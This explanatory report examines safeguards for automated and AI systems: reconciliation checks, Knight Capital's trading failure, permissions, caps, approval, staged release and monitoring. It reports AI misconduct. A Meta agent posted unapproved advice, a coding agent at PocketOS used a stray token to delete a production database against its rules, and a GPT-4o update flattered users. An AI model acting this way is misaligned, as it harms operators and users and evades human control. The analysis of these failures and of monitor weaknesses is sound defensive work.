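An exception queue is the list of cases a bot has passed to staff. Oshri and Plugge (2021), in *What Do You See in Your Bot?*, studied KAS Bank in the Netherlands, where a typical exception was a number field that contained letters. In a trial, 20 per cent of transactions became exceptions. At that rate, staff would have to repair 400 of the 2,000 transactions the bank wanted a bot to handle each week. Staff could often see little of the data the bot had received, and some found the work so discouraging that they looked for other jobs.

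The queue contains only the cases that the bot could not process, so staff who watch it closely will still miss every wrong entry that the bot processed without flagging. They may also become worse at recognising wrong entries. The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper*, which covers the research by Eulerich and colleagues, notes that employees who rely on bots may forget how to do the task themselves.

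A control total is a sum that someone calculates separately before the bot starts. For example, 100 invoices of £1,200 add up to £120,000. If the ledger shows £144,000 at the end of the first day, staff know that something is wrong. But the check does not reveal errors that leave the sum unchanged, such as swapping two suppliers' payments. It also fails if the total comes from the bot's own readings. If the bot reads €12,000 as €12, both sums contain the same mistake.

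In reconciliation, staff or a separate program compare each entry with a second record, such as the purchase order. This is the most thorough of the three checks, but it needs a second record that was not copied from the first, and some invoices have no purchase order. Companies may also ignore small differences to save time. If the retailer ignores differences below 2 per cent, a bot could add £20 to every £1,200 invoice without triggering the check.

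| Error | Exception queue | Control total | Comparison with purchase order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bot cannot read the amount | Finds it | Finds it | Finds it |
| The ledger shows £1,440 instead of £1,200 | Misses it | Finds it | Finds it |
| Two suppliers receive each other's payments | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it |
| The bot adds £20 to each £1,200 invoice | Misses it | Finds it | Misses it, with a 2 per cent tolerance |

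The retailer should therefore use all three and do the comparison before paying. If it waits for suppliers' monthly statements, it may find every error, but only after it has paid.

Průcha also suggests measuring how much a bot's processing time varies from case to case. If a bot usually needs three minutes for an invoice and finishes one in eight seconds, it has probably skipped something. Across his 12 bots, those with more variable times had much lower success rates, with a correlation of −0.91. This is an easy way to find unreliable bots, but it doesn't detect a change in what a field means, because typing 1,200 into the field takes the same time either way.

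Staff also have to carry out the checks that a policy requires. The US General Services Administration (GSA) had 119 active bots in December 2022, and its policy required three kinds of review: monitoring each bot against its normal activity, reading its logs every week and reassessing it every year. The GSA Office of Inspector General found that GSA had done none of them. The staff responsible for the weekly reviews had never received access to the logs. Managers told the auditors that many of the requirements were unrealistic, and in February 2023 GSA removed all three reviews from the policy. GSA maintained that the revised policy kept its bots secure. The auditors did not find losses that resulted from the missing reviews, but GSA would have had more difficulty detecting any losses without those reviews.

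### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was a US brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 a faulty software release cost it more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission investigated the failure, and its order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes what happened. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

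Knight used a program called SMARS to send customers' orders to the stock exchanges. SMARS could split a large order into many smaller ones. An old feature, Power Peg, used a counter to stop sending these smaller orders once the large order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

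In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight copied the code to its eight servers over several days, but a technician missed one of them. Nobody checked his work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

The trading programme began on 1 August. From 8:01 that morning, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The market opened at 9:30, so staff had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before it cost the firm any money.

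When trading started, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter. Another part of Knight's system recorded the customers' orders as complete, but SMARS did not receive that information. SMARS made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes.

Senior staff at Knight saw large holdings building up when the market opened. The account that held them had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it did not block further orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limit, so staff had to know it. The screen's figures also lagged behind the heavy trading. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

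The technicians looked for the fault while SMARS went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. The old Power Peg code then became active on those servers too. By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

The losses nearly bankrupted Knight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty.

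Knight's system made about 1,500 trades a second and lost the company an average of about $10 million a minute. Knight detected the problem fairly quickly once the market opened, so it probably spent most of the 45 minutes deciding what to do and stopping the orders. A tested way to disconnect SMARS would have been worth far more to Knight than the faster switch would be to the retailer.

The SEC also criticised Knight for not comparing the orders that left SMARS with those that entered it, a check called reconciliation. Knight traded too fast for a person to do this, but a program that compared the shares customers wanted with the shares SMARS had traded could have stopped SMARS within seconds.

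### Meta, March 2026

An error can also grow when a person acts on it. At Meta in March 2026, an employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague used an AI agent to analyse it. According to NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data*, the agent posted its answer on the forum without asking the colleague's permission. The answer was wrong, and an employee who followed it gave engineers access to company and user data they were not authorised to see.

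The exposure lasted "almost two hours" according to Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, and more than two according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, which cites the news site The Information. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating but said that nobody had mishandled user data.

Meta's spokesperson emphasised that the agent had only answered a question, that a notice identified it as a bot, and that the engineer could have made other checks. This is a reasonable account of how the access changed, but it understates what the agent did, because the agent also posted the answer to a forum without its user's approval. If the agent had shown the answer only to its user, he might have spotted the mistake or kept the answer to himself.

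At Meta, an employee carried an agent's mistake further by acting on it, although companies often require a person to approve an agent's actions to stop such mistakes. Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, told ITPro that the agent "just needed a human to trust its output". The agent did not need access to the data, because the employee could already change who could see it.

The agent gave one piece of bad advice, the employee acted on it, and the exposure continued until someone ended it. Machine speed had little to do with the harm. To limit this kind of error, a company can require a second engineer to approve any change that gives many people access to sensitive data, whether a colleague or an agent suggested it.

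### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a more general explanation of why small faults become disasters. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, he argued that two features of a system are dangerous together.

In a system with complex interactions, parts affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. On an assembly line, by contrast, a fault at one station usually affects the next one, and workers can see where it began. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last, with little spare time or room for improvisation. Operators of a nuclear plant, for example, cannot postpone removing heat from the reactor. A university is loosely coupled, since it can postpone a lecture without much harm.

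In a system with both features, several small failures can combine in a way that operators do not understand until it is too late. Perrow called this a "normal accident" because such accidents are an inherent property of the system, not because they are frequent. Extra safeguards may not prevent them, because each safeguard is another part that can interact with the rest.

Knight fits this theory well. The disaster required an unused feature, a counter that someone had moved seven years earlier, a reused setting and a missed server, none of which would have caused it alone. The system was also so fast that staff had to act before they understood the problem. They sensibly guessed that the new code was the cause and removed it, which activated the fault on seven more servers.

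The SEC's order also supports the simpler explanation that Knight was careless. The SEC points out that a second technician could have found the missed server and prevented the event. Researchers who study high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous systems with few serious accidents, likewise dispute that such accidents are inevitable.

Perrow's supporters could reply that some other combination of faults would eventually have caused an accident at Knight, and there is some evidence for this. In October 2011, a Knight trading desk accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem without considering more broadly how to stop erroneous orders. But both accidents happened at a company with poor controls, so they cannot show whether better controls would have been enough. The theory is also hard to test, because it is easy to call a system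 complex and tightly coupled after it has failed.

The other cases fit Perrow's theory less well. The invoice bot follows a fixed sequence, and a company often has days between entering an invoice and paying it. Under Perrow's theory, the bot would not be especially dangerous, yet it can still lose the company £480,000 if nobody checks the entries. The retailer's ten wrongful refunds a day are similar. At Meta, the agent's uninvited post was an unexpected interaction, but as far as the published accounts show, nothing forced the employee to act before checking the advice.

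The theory therefore helps most with fast failures such as Knight's, while late discovery explains more of the harm in slow ones. A company can still reduce both kinds of failure by loosening the coupling. If the retailer holds each refund for 24 hours, staff who find a fault can cancel the last day's wrongful refunds. But if the fault takes ten days to detect, the hold stops only 10 of 100 wrongful refunds, and every honest customer waits an extra day. Knight could not have held its customers' orders that long, but caps on spending and actions could have stopped SMARS before anyone understood what was wrong with it.

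## Limits set in advance: permissions, caps and staged release

Knight's staff took about 45 minutes to stop SMARS, and the retailer in the earlier example took 12 days to stop its wrongful refunds. Companies can try to shorten those times, and they can also restrict what a system can do, so that a limit is in effect before anyone notices a problem. In the growth formula, such a limit either lowers the rate of harmful actions or caps their total.

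The main official advice on limits for agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote it with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency (NSA), and agencies from Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. NSA (2026) announced the guide on 30 April. The agencies advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Whether paying refunds is low-risk depends largely on the limits the retailer sets.

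### Least privilege and short-lived credentials

Least privilege means giving a system only the access its task requires. The retailer's assistant needs to look up orders and request refunds, but not to change prices or delete order records. The payment system could also block any refund that exceeds what the customer paid or goes to a different card. A customer who persuaded the assistant to request a refund she wasn't owed might then get back the £40 she paid, but no more.

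The payment system has to enforce this rule. If the retailer only writes "never refund more than the customer paid" in the assistant's instructions, the model will usually comply, but a long or confusing conversation may lead it to refund too much.

Least privilege does not prevent mistakes within the permitted task, such as the ten wrongful refunds a day. It also takes work to maintain. Users can run Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in a sandbox, a closed-off area where its tools can do little damage. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this option as safe but high-maintenance, because users have to configure each new capability.

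Companies are tempted to grant too much access because of that work. In one of the guide's scenarios, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at the start. An attacker then takes over a minor tool the agent uses and can alter contracts and approve payments through it. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which a trusted system uses its powers on behalf of someone who doesn't have them.

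A credential proves that a program is allowed to do something. It can be a password or a token, which is a long string of characters. A short-lived credential expires after a few minutes or when the job ends. The retailer could issue a new token for each refund, valid for five minutes and one order. If a copy ended up in a log file, nobody could use it the next day.

The retailer then can't issue refunds if the service that issues the tokens fails. A short-lived token can also still be used for wrongful refunds until it expires, and an agent that can request new tokens whenever it likes effectively has a permanent one. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn about a related mistake, in which a system checks permissions only once, at start-up. They recommend checking them on every request.

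There is little research on how well these measures work for agents in practice. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 papers, most of them on agent security. Eleven described attacks and only two dealt with operations. The review found the research weak on controls for deployed systems and on ways to withdraw permissions. The case for least privilege therefore rests mostly on long experience with ordinary software. That experience is probably a good guide here, because a payment system can reject a forbidden request regardless of whether a person, a script or an agent sent it.

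### Caps and automatic cut-outs

A cap limits how many actions a system may take, or how much money it may spend, in a given period. Once the count or rate passes a threshold, a cut-out switches the function off until a person turns it back on.

Suppose the retailer's assistant pays 5,000 valid refunds on a normal day, and the retailer sets a daily limit of 6,000. Without a limit, the forum trick from the earlier example, which doubles wrongful refunds every day, would produce 10,230 of them in ten days. The limit first takes effect on the eighth day, when 1,280 people try the trick.

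With a cap that resets at midnight, the assistant pays about 7,600 wrongful refunds over the ten days. It also turns away about 3,300 honest customers, because people using the trick have taken part of each day's allowance. With a cut-out, refunds stop late on the eighth day, after about 2,500 wrongful ones. This ends the losses, but honest customers then have to wait for staff to handle their refunds.

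A lower threshold of 5,300 refunds a day would save more money, because the cut-out would trip on the sixth day, after about 630 wrongful refunds. But it would also trip whenever rightful refunds rose about 6 per cent above normal, which would probably happen every January as customers returned Christmas presents. Staff who have to reset a cut-out every few days may eventually raise the threshold or remove the cut-out. Neither threshold would stop the original ten wrongful refunds a day.

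Caps on value also stop errors in the amount paid. If no single refund can exceed £100, a misplaced decimal point cannot turn a £40 refund into £4,000. But the assistant might then split a £300 refund into three payments, so the retailer also needs a cap on the total for each order and each customer.

A cap must block the action, which Knight's $2 million limit did not do. It should also fail closed, meaning that the system stops when its safeguard is unavailable. If the retailer's payment program cannot read the day's refund total, it blocks all refunds until it can. The drawback is that an hour-long outage in the refund counter stops refunds for an hour and angers customers.

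A milder cut-out removes some of a system's permissions but leaves it running. ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest restricting an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly. The retailer's assistant could keep talking to customers and preparing refunds, but a clerk would have to release the money.

### Human approval

A company can require a person's approval before an agent takes any action that could do unacceptable damage even once. The joint guide recommends classifying an agent's actions by their likely impact and how easily they can be reversed, and requiring approval where an error would have serious consequences, such as when an agent wants to delete critical records. The designers or operators should decide which actions need approval. If the agent decides, the misjudgement that leads it to choose a harmful action may also lead it to skip the approval.

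Approval takes a lot of staff time when there are many actions. If a clerk needs two minutes to check a refund, checking 5,000 refunds a day takes 167 hours, or about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. The retailer could require approval only for refunds above £200. If that covers 100 refunds a day, one clerk can check them in under three and a half hours, but most of the wrongful refunds, at around £40 each, would go through unchecked.

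People also stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 per cent of the permission requests they see. This high rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of those requests are probably for harmless commands, as Anthropic acknowledges.

A more informative test used commands known to be dangerous. According to the blog Hyrax, Anthropic's testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6 per cent. The rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. A classifier, here a program that judges whether each command is dangerous, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

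Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish these figures, because it used the comparison to justify making automatic checking the default for many subscribers. Testers may also be less careful than people protecting their own files. Even so, a fall from 17 to 5 per cent within a session is hard to explain except by fatigue. The classifier is not a complete solution either, since it let 116 dangerous commands through.

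Hyrax also reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, but they seem to read it. A company will therefore probably get better decisions if it asks people for approval rarely and about something substantial. At the retailer, a manager could approve each change to the refund rules and leave individual refunds to the payment program.

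### Backups and delayed deletion

A backup protects data only if the system that might destroy the original cannot also destroy the copy. The retailer should therefore keep copies of its orders and refund ledger in a separate account that the assistant has no credentials for. Michael Vallas of Goldilock Secure argues that even an "offline" backup fails if an agent inside the company can still reach it. He has a commercial interest, since his company sells equipment that physically disconnects systems, but his point holds regardless.

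Besides paying for storage, the company can still lose any data added since the last backup. If it copies its records every night and loses the originals at six in the evening, it loses most of a day's orders. Staff also need to practise restoring the copies, or they may discover during an emergency that a file is missing. Backups are less useful against errors that build up slowly, because they copy the errors too. If invoices are entered as £1,440 instead of £1,200 for 20 days, the recent backups contain the same wrong figures. A backup also can't recover money that has left the company's account.

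Companies can also delay deletion. When someone deletes a file, the system hides it immediately but erases it only after, say, 48 hours. This has few drawbacks, although a company that wants to remove private data quickly needs an exception. The delay doesn't help if nobody notices the deletion in time, or if the agent is also allowed to erase the hidden files.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS is a small American company that makes software car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, which its customers were using. The company's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds.

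The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. When a credential did not match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It searched for a token that would let it do so and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage its web addresses, but the token also gave permission to delete volumes. The agent sent a single command, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation.

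Railway's ordinary backups were in the same volume and disappeared with it. The newest backup PocketOS could use was three months old. On Saturday, customers came to collect rental cars, and the firms had no record of those customers. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway later recovered the data. Its engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company also keeps disaster backups at another site. Crane confirmed the recovery on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). PocketOS's customers had to do without the data for about three days.

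PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it listed the rules it had broken. A language model composes such an answer after the event, so the reply is weak evidence of why the agent acted, although headlines called it a confession. It is less useful than Crane's conclusion that written instructions are only advice to a model and that the services it calls have to enforce the limits.

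A company should assume that an agent can use any token in a file the agent can read, whether or not the company meant to give it access. Some critics blamed PocketOS for giving its agent too much access. Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it," according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*.

The limits described above would have performed very differently here.

| Limit | Situation at PocketOS | Would it have held? |
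|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | In place | No |
| Token that can only change web addresses | Railway did not offer one | Yes |
| Token for a single environment | Available but not used | Only if that environment was not production |
| Token that expires after each job | Not used | Probably, because the agent would have found an expired token |
| Cap or cut-out on the number of actions | Not in place | No, because one command was enough |
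| Approval by a person through a separate channel | Not in place | Yes, if the person read the request |
| 48-hour delay before deletion | On Railway's website, but not for commands sent by programs | Yes, because staff could have undone the deletion |
| Backups that the agent could not reach | Kept by Railway | Yes for the data, but recovery took about three days |

Railway and its critics disagree about the tokens. Abdelwahab writes that a narrower token existed but that the website didn't make the choice obvious. The Daily WTF, a site about software mistakes, points out that even Railway's narrowest token allowed any action within one environment. A token for changing web addresses in production could therefore also delete the production database.

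The delay would have been the most worthwhile safeguard. A properly restricted token would have prevented the deletion altogether, but only if someone had realised beforehand that a token for web addresses could be dangerous, whereas the delay required no such foresight. Crane says he contacted Railway within ten minutes, which would have left almost all of the 48-hour delay to undo the deletion. Railway has since applied the delay to commands sent by programs.

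Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's newer connection for agents, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. The fixed set limits the kinds of damage an agent can do. But Abdelwahab's claim that the connection makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong, because an agent can still use a permitted tool wrongly, as the retailer's assistant does ten times a day.

### Staged release

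In a staged release, a company first gives a new version to a small share of users, and gives it to more users only if the measurements stay good. This limits the damage from faults that testing missed, including faults that no permission or cap would block.

Suppose the retailer changes the assistant's instructions, and the new version fails in 1 of 100 conversations instead of 1 in 10,000. If all customers get it at once, about 1,000 conversations fail each day. If 1 per cent of customers get it, the new version handles 1,000 conversations a day and about 10 fail. The old version would fail about once every ten days at that volume, so staff can see the problem within a day. They could stop the release after three failures in one day. With the faulty version, this rule would stop the release on the first day 99.7 per cent of the time. If the new version failed no more often than the old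 one, the rule would give a false alarm about once in 18 years.

Smaller increases in the failure rate are much harder to detect. If the rate rises from 1 to 2 in 10,000, the 1 per cent stage produces a failure every five days on average instead of every ten. The three-failure rule would take about 870 days on average to stop this version.

A better test is to count failures over a longer period. Suppose staff accept a 5 per cent chance of rejecting a new version that is no worse than the old one, and want a 90 per cent chance of catching one that fails twice as often (a one-sided 5 per cent test with 90 per cent power). They would need to count failures for about 124 days and reject the new version if they counted 19 or more. In that time, the old version would fail 12.4 times on average, and a version that fails twice as often would fail 24.8 times.

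| Failure rate of the new version | Bad conversations a day, full release | Bad conversations a day, 1% stage | Time for the 1% stage to show the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (unchanged) | 10 | 0.1 | No change to find |
| 2 in 10,000 | 20 | 0.2 | About four months |
| 10 in 10,000 | 100 | 1 | Less than a week |
| 100 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | Less than a day |

Staged release therefore catches large regressions (changes for the worse) but not small ones. Few companies would wait four months to release a change in instructions, and by then the retailer would probably have made several more changes.

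Staff need about 124,000 conversations to detect the doubling, whatever the size of the stage, so waiting would not reduce the damage. Over that many conversations, the new version would make about 12 more wrongful refunds than the old one, costing roughly £500. Reaching that number takes four months at 1 per cent of traffic and a little over a day at full release. The retailer should therefore use the small stage for a few days to rule out a disaster, then widen the release and keep counting wrongful refunds.

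These figures assume that staff recognise every failure. To do that, they would have to read all 1,000 conversations each day, which would take 33 hours at two minutes each. If they recognise only half of the failures, the four months become eight. The 1 per cent must also resemble the other customers. If the retailer tries the new version on its own employees, it will learn little about customers who are angry, write in Polish or are trying to cheat.

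A company can also give an agent its powers in stages. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend increasing access and independence gradually, and reducing them after failures. The retailer's assistant could begin by drafting refunds for a clerk, then pay refunds of up to £20 by itself, and later up to £100. Each step exposes the retailer to slightly more risk, but staff take it only after seeing how the assistant handled the previous one.

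### OpenAI's sycophantic update, April 2025

A staged release also fails if the company measures the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them when it should not have. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update also encouraged anger and impulsive actions, which could be dangerous for people with mental health problems.

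OpenAI's automated tests of the update, which ran it on prepared questions, generally gave good results. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users, and the group seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, employees who try out each model by talking to it, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, but it had not asked the testers to look for it, and none of its pre-release tests measured it.

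Testers were uneasy about the update, but OpenAI released it because users in the trial had responded well. The company later described the decision as "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback therefore started four days after the release began, and the old version was fully back after about five days.

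A larger trial would probably not have helped. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, mentions 500 million weekly users, so a trial on even 0.1 per cent of them would have included 500,000 people. OpenAI's measure counted some of the failures as successes because people often like flattery, and more users would only have made the misleading result look more certain. The retailer could make the same mistake if it judged its assistant by customer ratings, because a customer who receives £40 she isn't owed will probably give the assistant a high rating.

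User ratings may also have helped cause the fault. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more answers like those that score well. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked useful alone, together weakened the main score that had limited sycophancy. If so, the A/B test was a poor check on the training, because both relied partly on what users liked.

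Afterwards, OpenAI said that it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even minor changes. Giving more weight to testers' judgement is the most important of these promises, because a test for sycophancy will not find the next fault that nobody has thought to measure. Relying on testers will also sometimes delay a good update because of an experienced tester's vague feeling, and OpenAI will have to accept that delay even when its figures look excellent.

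## Detecting failures in live use

Even with permissions, caps and staged release, the retailer's assistant can keep paying ten wrongful refunds a day. The retailer has to find them while the assistant is working, and it loses more money the longer this takes (the detection delay).

A warning can come from measurements of the service, a program that judges conversations, a person who reads some of them, a customer, an employee, the records of another system, or an outsider. These sources miss different failures, so a company needs several. How much it should spend on each depends largely on how rare a failure is and whether the people who notice it have a reason to report it.

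### What to monitor

Rao and colleagues sort the monitoring of AI systems into six categories, based on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025. They also list the difficulties of each.

| Category | What the retailer might ask | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the assistant still pay only the refunds that customers are owed? | Few reliable correct answers to compare with; detecting drift |
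| Operational | Does it reply quickly, and does the payment program respond? | Logs scattered over many systems |
| Human factors | Do customers understand its replies and act on them sensibly? | Little research on how users and AI systems influence each other; feedback takes effort to collect |
| Security | Is anyone attacking or misusing it? | Detecting deceptive behaviour |
| Compliance | Does it follow consumer and privacy law? | Complicated policies; little tracking of broken terms of service |
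| Large-scale impacts | Does it make shopping harder for whole groups of customers? | No agreed measures of benefit to people |

The assistant can do well in one category and badly in another. On a day when it pays ten wrongful refunds, it may answer every customer within a second and break no privacy rule. A company that monitors only its servers would not notice the problem.

Some difficulties affect all six categories. Workshop participants complained that there were no trusted standards for monitoring, it was often unclear what to measure, and nobody knew what to do with an alert. They also mentioned the cost and the shortage of qualified staff. Participants talked relatively more about human factors than the papers did, which dealt more with security. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the human side.

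### Service measurements

Service measurements are numbers that software records as it runs, such as response times, error counts, refunds per hour and the daily bill for the language model. A program compares each number with a limit and alerts staff when the number passes it. This monitoring costs little to run and covers all the traffic.

Monitoring totals, such as hourly spending, works well for failures that change them. Jared Phipps of JetStream Security, a company that sells controls for agents, says in IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* that a rogue agent is usually stuck in a loop rather than planning a grand cyberattack. An agent in a loop keeps calling the language model, so a limit on hourly spending would reveal it.

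Small failures are hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. The assistant pays about 5,000 valid refunds a day, and chance alone typically moves a count of that size by about 70 (the square root of 5,000), so ten extra refunds a day would not stand out. Staff could add up the refunds over many days, but the excess would take about 450 days to reach three times the typical chance variation. By then, sales, seasons and new products would have changed the normal level many times.

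Microsoft's records show how often automatic alerts of this kind miss problems. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers hundreds of thousands of incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 in services such as Azure OpenAI, which gives companies access to language models. It compares these with an equal number of incidents in Microsoft's other cloud services and excludes any that engineers were still working on.

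| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people detected | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among monitors' alerts | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Mean time to mitigate, in normalised units | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Different monitors per 100 incidents that monitors reported | 25.9 | 74.4 |

Mitigating an incident means ending its effect on customers, even if the cause remains. Microsoft does not publish the actual times, so the units are useful only for comparison. On average, the AI incidents took about 1.7 times as long to mitigate. (The paper also gives a ratio of 1.83, which does not match its averages.) Even among incidents that monitors detected, AI incidents took longer, so the larger share of human reports cannot fully explain the difference.

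Some of the gap may reflect how new the AI services were. Almost half of them, 45.9 per cent, were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of their monitors from other kinds of service. The data end in February 2024, and the monitors have probably improved since.

The study also concerns cloud service incidents, not harmful answers in general. Chen and colleagues examined a smaller set of severe incidents in detail. Of these, 49.8 per cent were slow or failing services, 35.7 per cent were failed deployments, and only 14.5 per cent were invalid outputs, such as poor answers or a malfunctioning content filter. Users reported many of the invalid outputs. Microsoft's records also contain only the incidents that people or monitors detected, so a fault like the retailer's would be missing until it was detected.

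### Automated graders and classifiers

Finding a wrongful refund in the conversation itself requires a program that evaluates what the assistant said and did. A classifier sorts each conversation into categories, such as "refund allowed" and "refund not allowed". A grader, usually a language model, scores each conversation against written criteria. The retailer would supply the conversation, order record and refund rules, and get an alert or score for every conversation within seconds or minutes.

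A grader mostly finds the failures its criteria describe. If the retailer asks it to look for wrongful refunds, it may pass a polite reply that advises a customer to dry a wet kettle in the oven.

Staff need correct answers to test a grader against, but Rao and colleagues report that these are often late, expensive or unavailable. The retailer can produce some by having two clerks separately judge the same 500 old refunds and then discussing any disagreements. It would have to repeat the work whenever the refund rules change.

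Chen and colleagues list three ways to detect invalid outputs: let the model judge its own answer, train another model on examples labelled by people, or ask the same question several times and compare the answers. They consider none of these methods both cheap and fully effective. For example, repeating the question can reveal a refund that the assistant grants only one time in 50, but it won't reveal an error if the assistant misreads a rule the same way every time.

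### Judging a whole sequence of actions

Some failures are visible only across several steps. Suppose a customer reports that her parcel never arrived, and the assistant sends a replacement. The next day she says she would prefer her money back, and the assistant refunds the order. The shop's rules allow a replacement or a refund for a lost parcel, but not both. A grader that checks each action separately approves both actions, while a grader that checks everything under that order number can detect that the customer received both remedies.

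The agent's individual actions at PocketOS were also ordinary, since coding agents often read files, use tokens and delete test data. The warning sign was the combination of working in the staging environment, taking a token from an unrelated file, and using it on a volume the agent had not checked.

Judging steps one at a time also multiplies false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless steps, and an agent takes 20 steps to finish a job, about 18 per cent of harmless jobs will be flagged at least once (1 − 0.99^20). A monitor that judges the whole job makes one decision and has more evidence to base it on.

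Research by OpenAI supports giving monitors more of the record. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitors with access to a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts) did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only the actions and final outputs. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, reports that a weak monitor also gets better at checking a strong agent when it has more computing power for its own reasoning, and that it benefits more if it can read the agent's reasoning. Both results suggest that the steps before an action contain evidence missing from the action alone, though neither directly compares monitoring whole jobs with monitoring single steps.

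However, a verdict on the whole job comes after the last step, when the money may already be gone. The retailer could have the grader reread the conversation after every step, but for a 20-step job it would then read 210 steps (1 + 2 + ... + 20) instead of 20. A reasonable compromise is to judge the conversation so far just before any step that pays money or deletes something, and again at the end.

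### Random human review

In random review, staff read a sample of conversations, each with the same chance of being selected. They list the failures they find and estimate how common each kind is. They can also recognise problems that nobody had thought to look for, such as the advice about the kettle and the oven.

Reading a sample of conversations is a slow way to find rare failures. If staff read 1,000 of the 100,000 daily conversations, they will come across a wrongful refund once every 10 days on average, with about a one-in-seven chance that it will take more than 20 days. Reading that many conversations also takes about four full-time employees.

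Even a month of this gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate. Staff would read 30,000 conversations and find about three wrongful refunds. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 2 to 29 a day.

Common failures are much easier to find. If the assistant gives bad safety advice in 1.5 per cent of conversations, a random sample of 200 conversations has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one case. A small daily random sample is therefore worthwhile, as long as the retailer does not rely on it to find rare errors.

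### False alarms and the base rate

An automated monitor can read every conversation, but rarity causes trouble here too. Suppose the retailer's monitor catches 95 per cent of the conversations with a wrongful refund and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the others:

real alerts = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 a day

false alarms = 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 a day

share of alerts that are real = 9.5/1,009.5 ≈ 0.9 per cent

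When the base rate (the share of bad cases in the whole population) is very low, as here, even a small error rate on the good cases produces far more alerts than the bad cases do. Staff would need 34 hours a day to check these alerts and would see about 105 false alarms for each real one. They would probably begin to dismiss alerts without reading them properly, much as Anthropic's testers let more dangerous commands through as a session went on.

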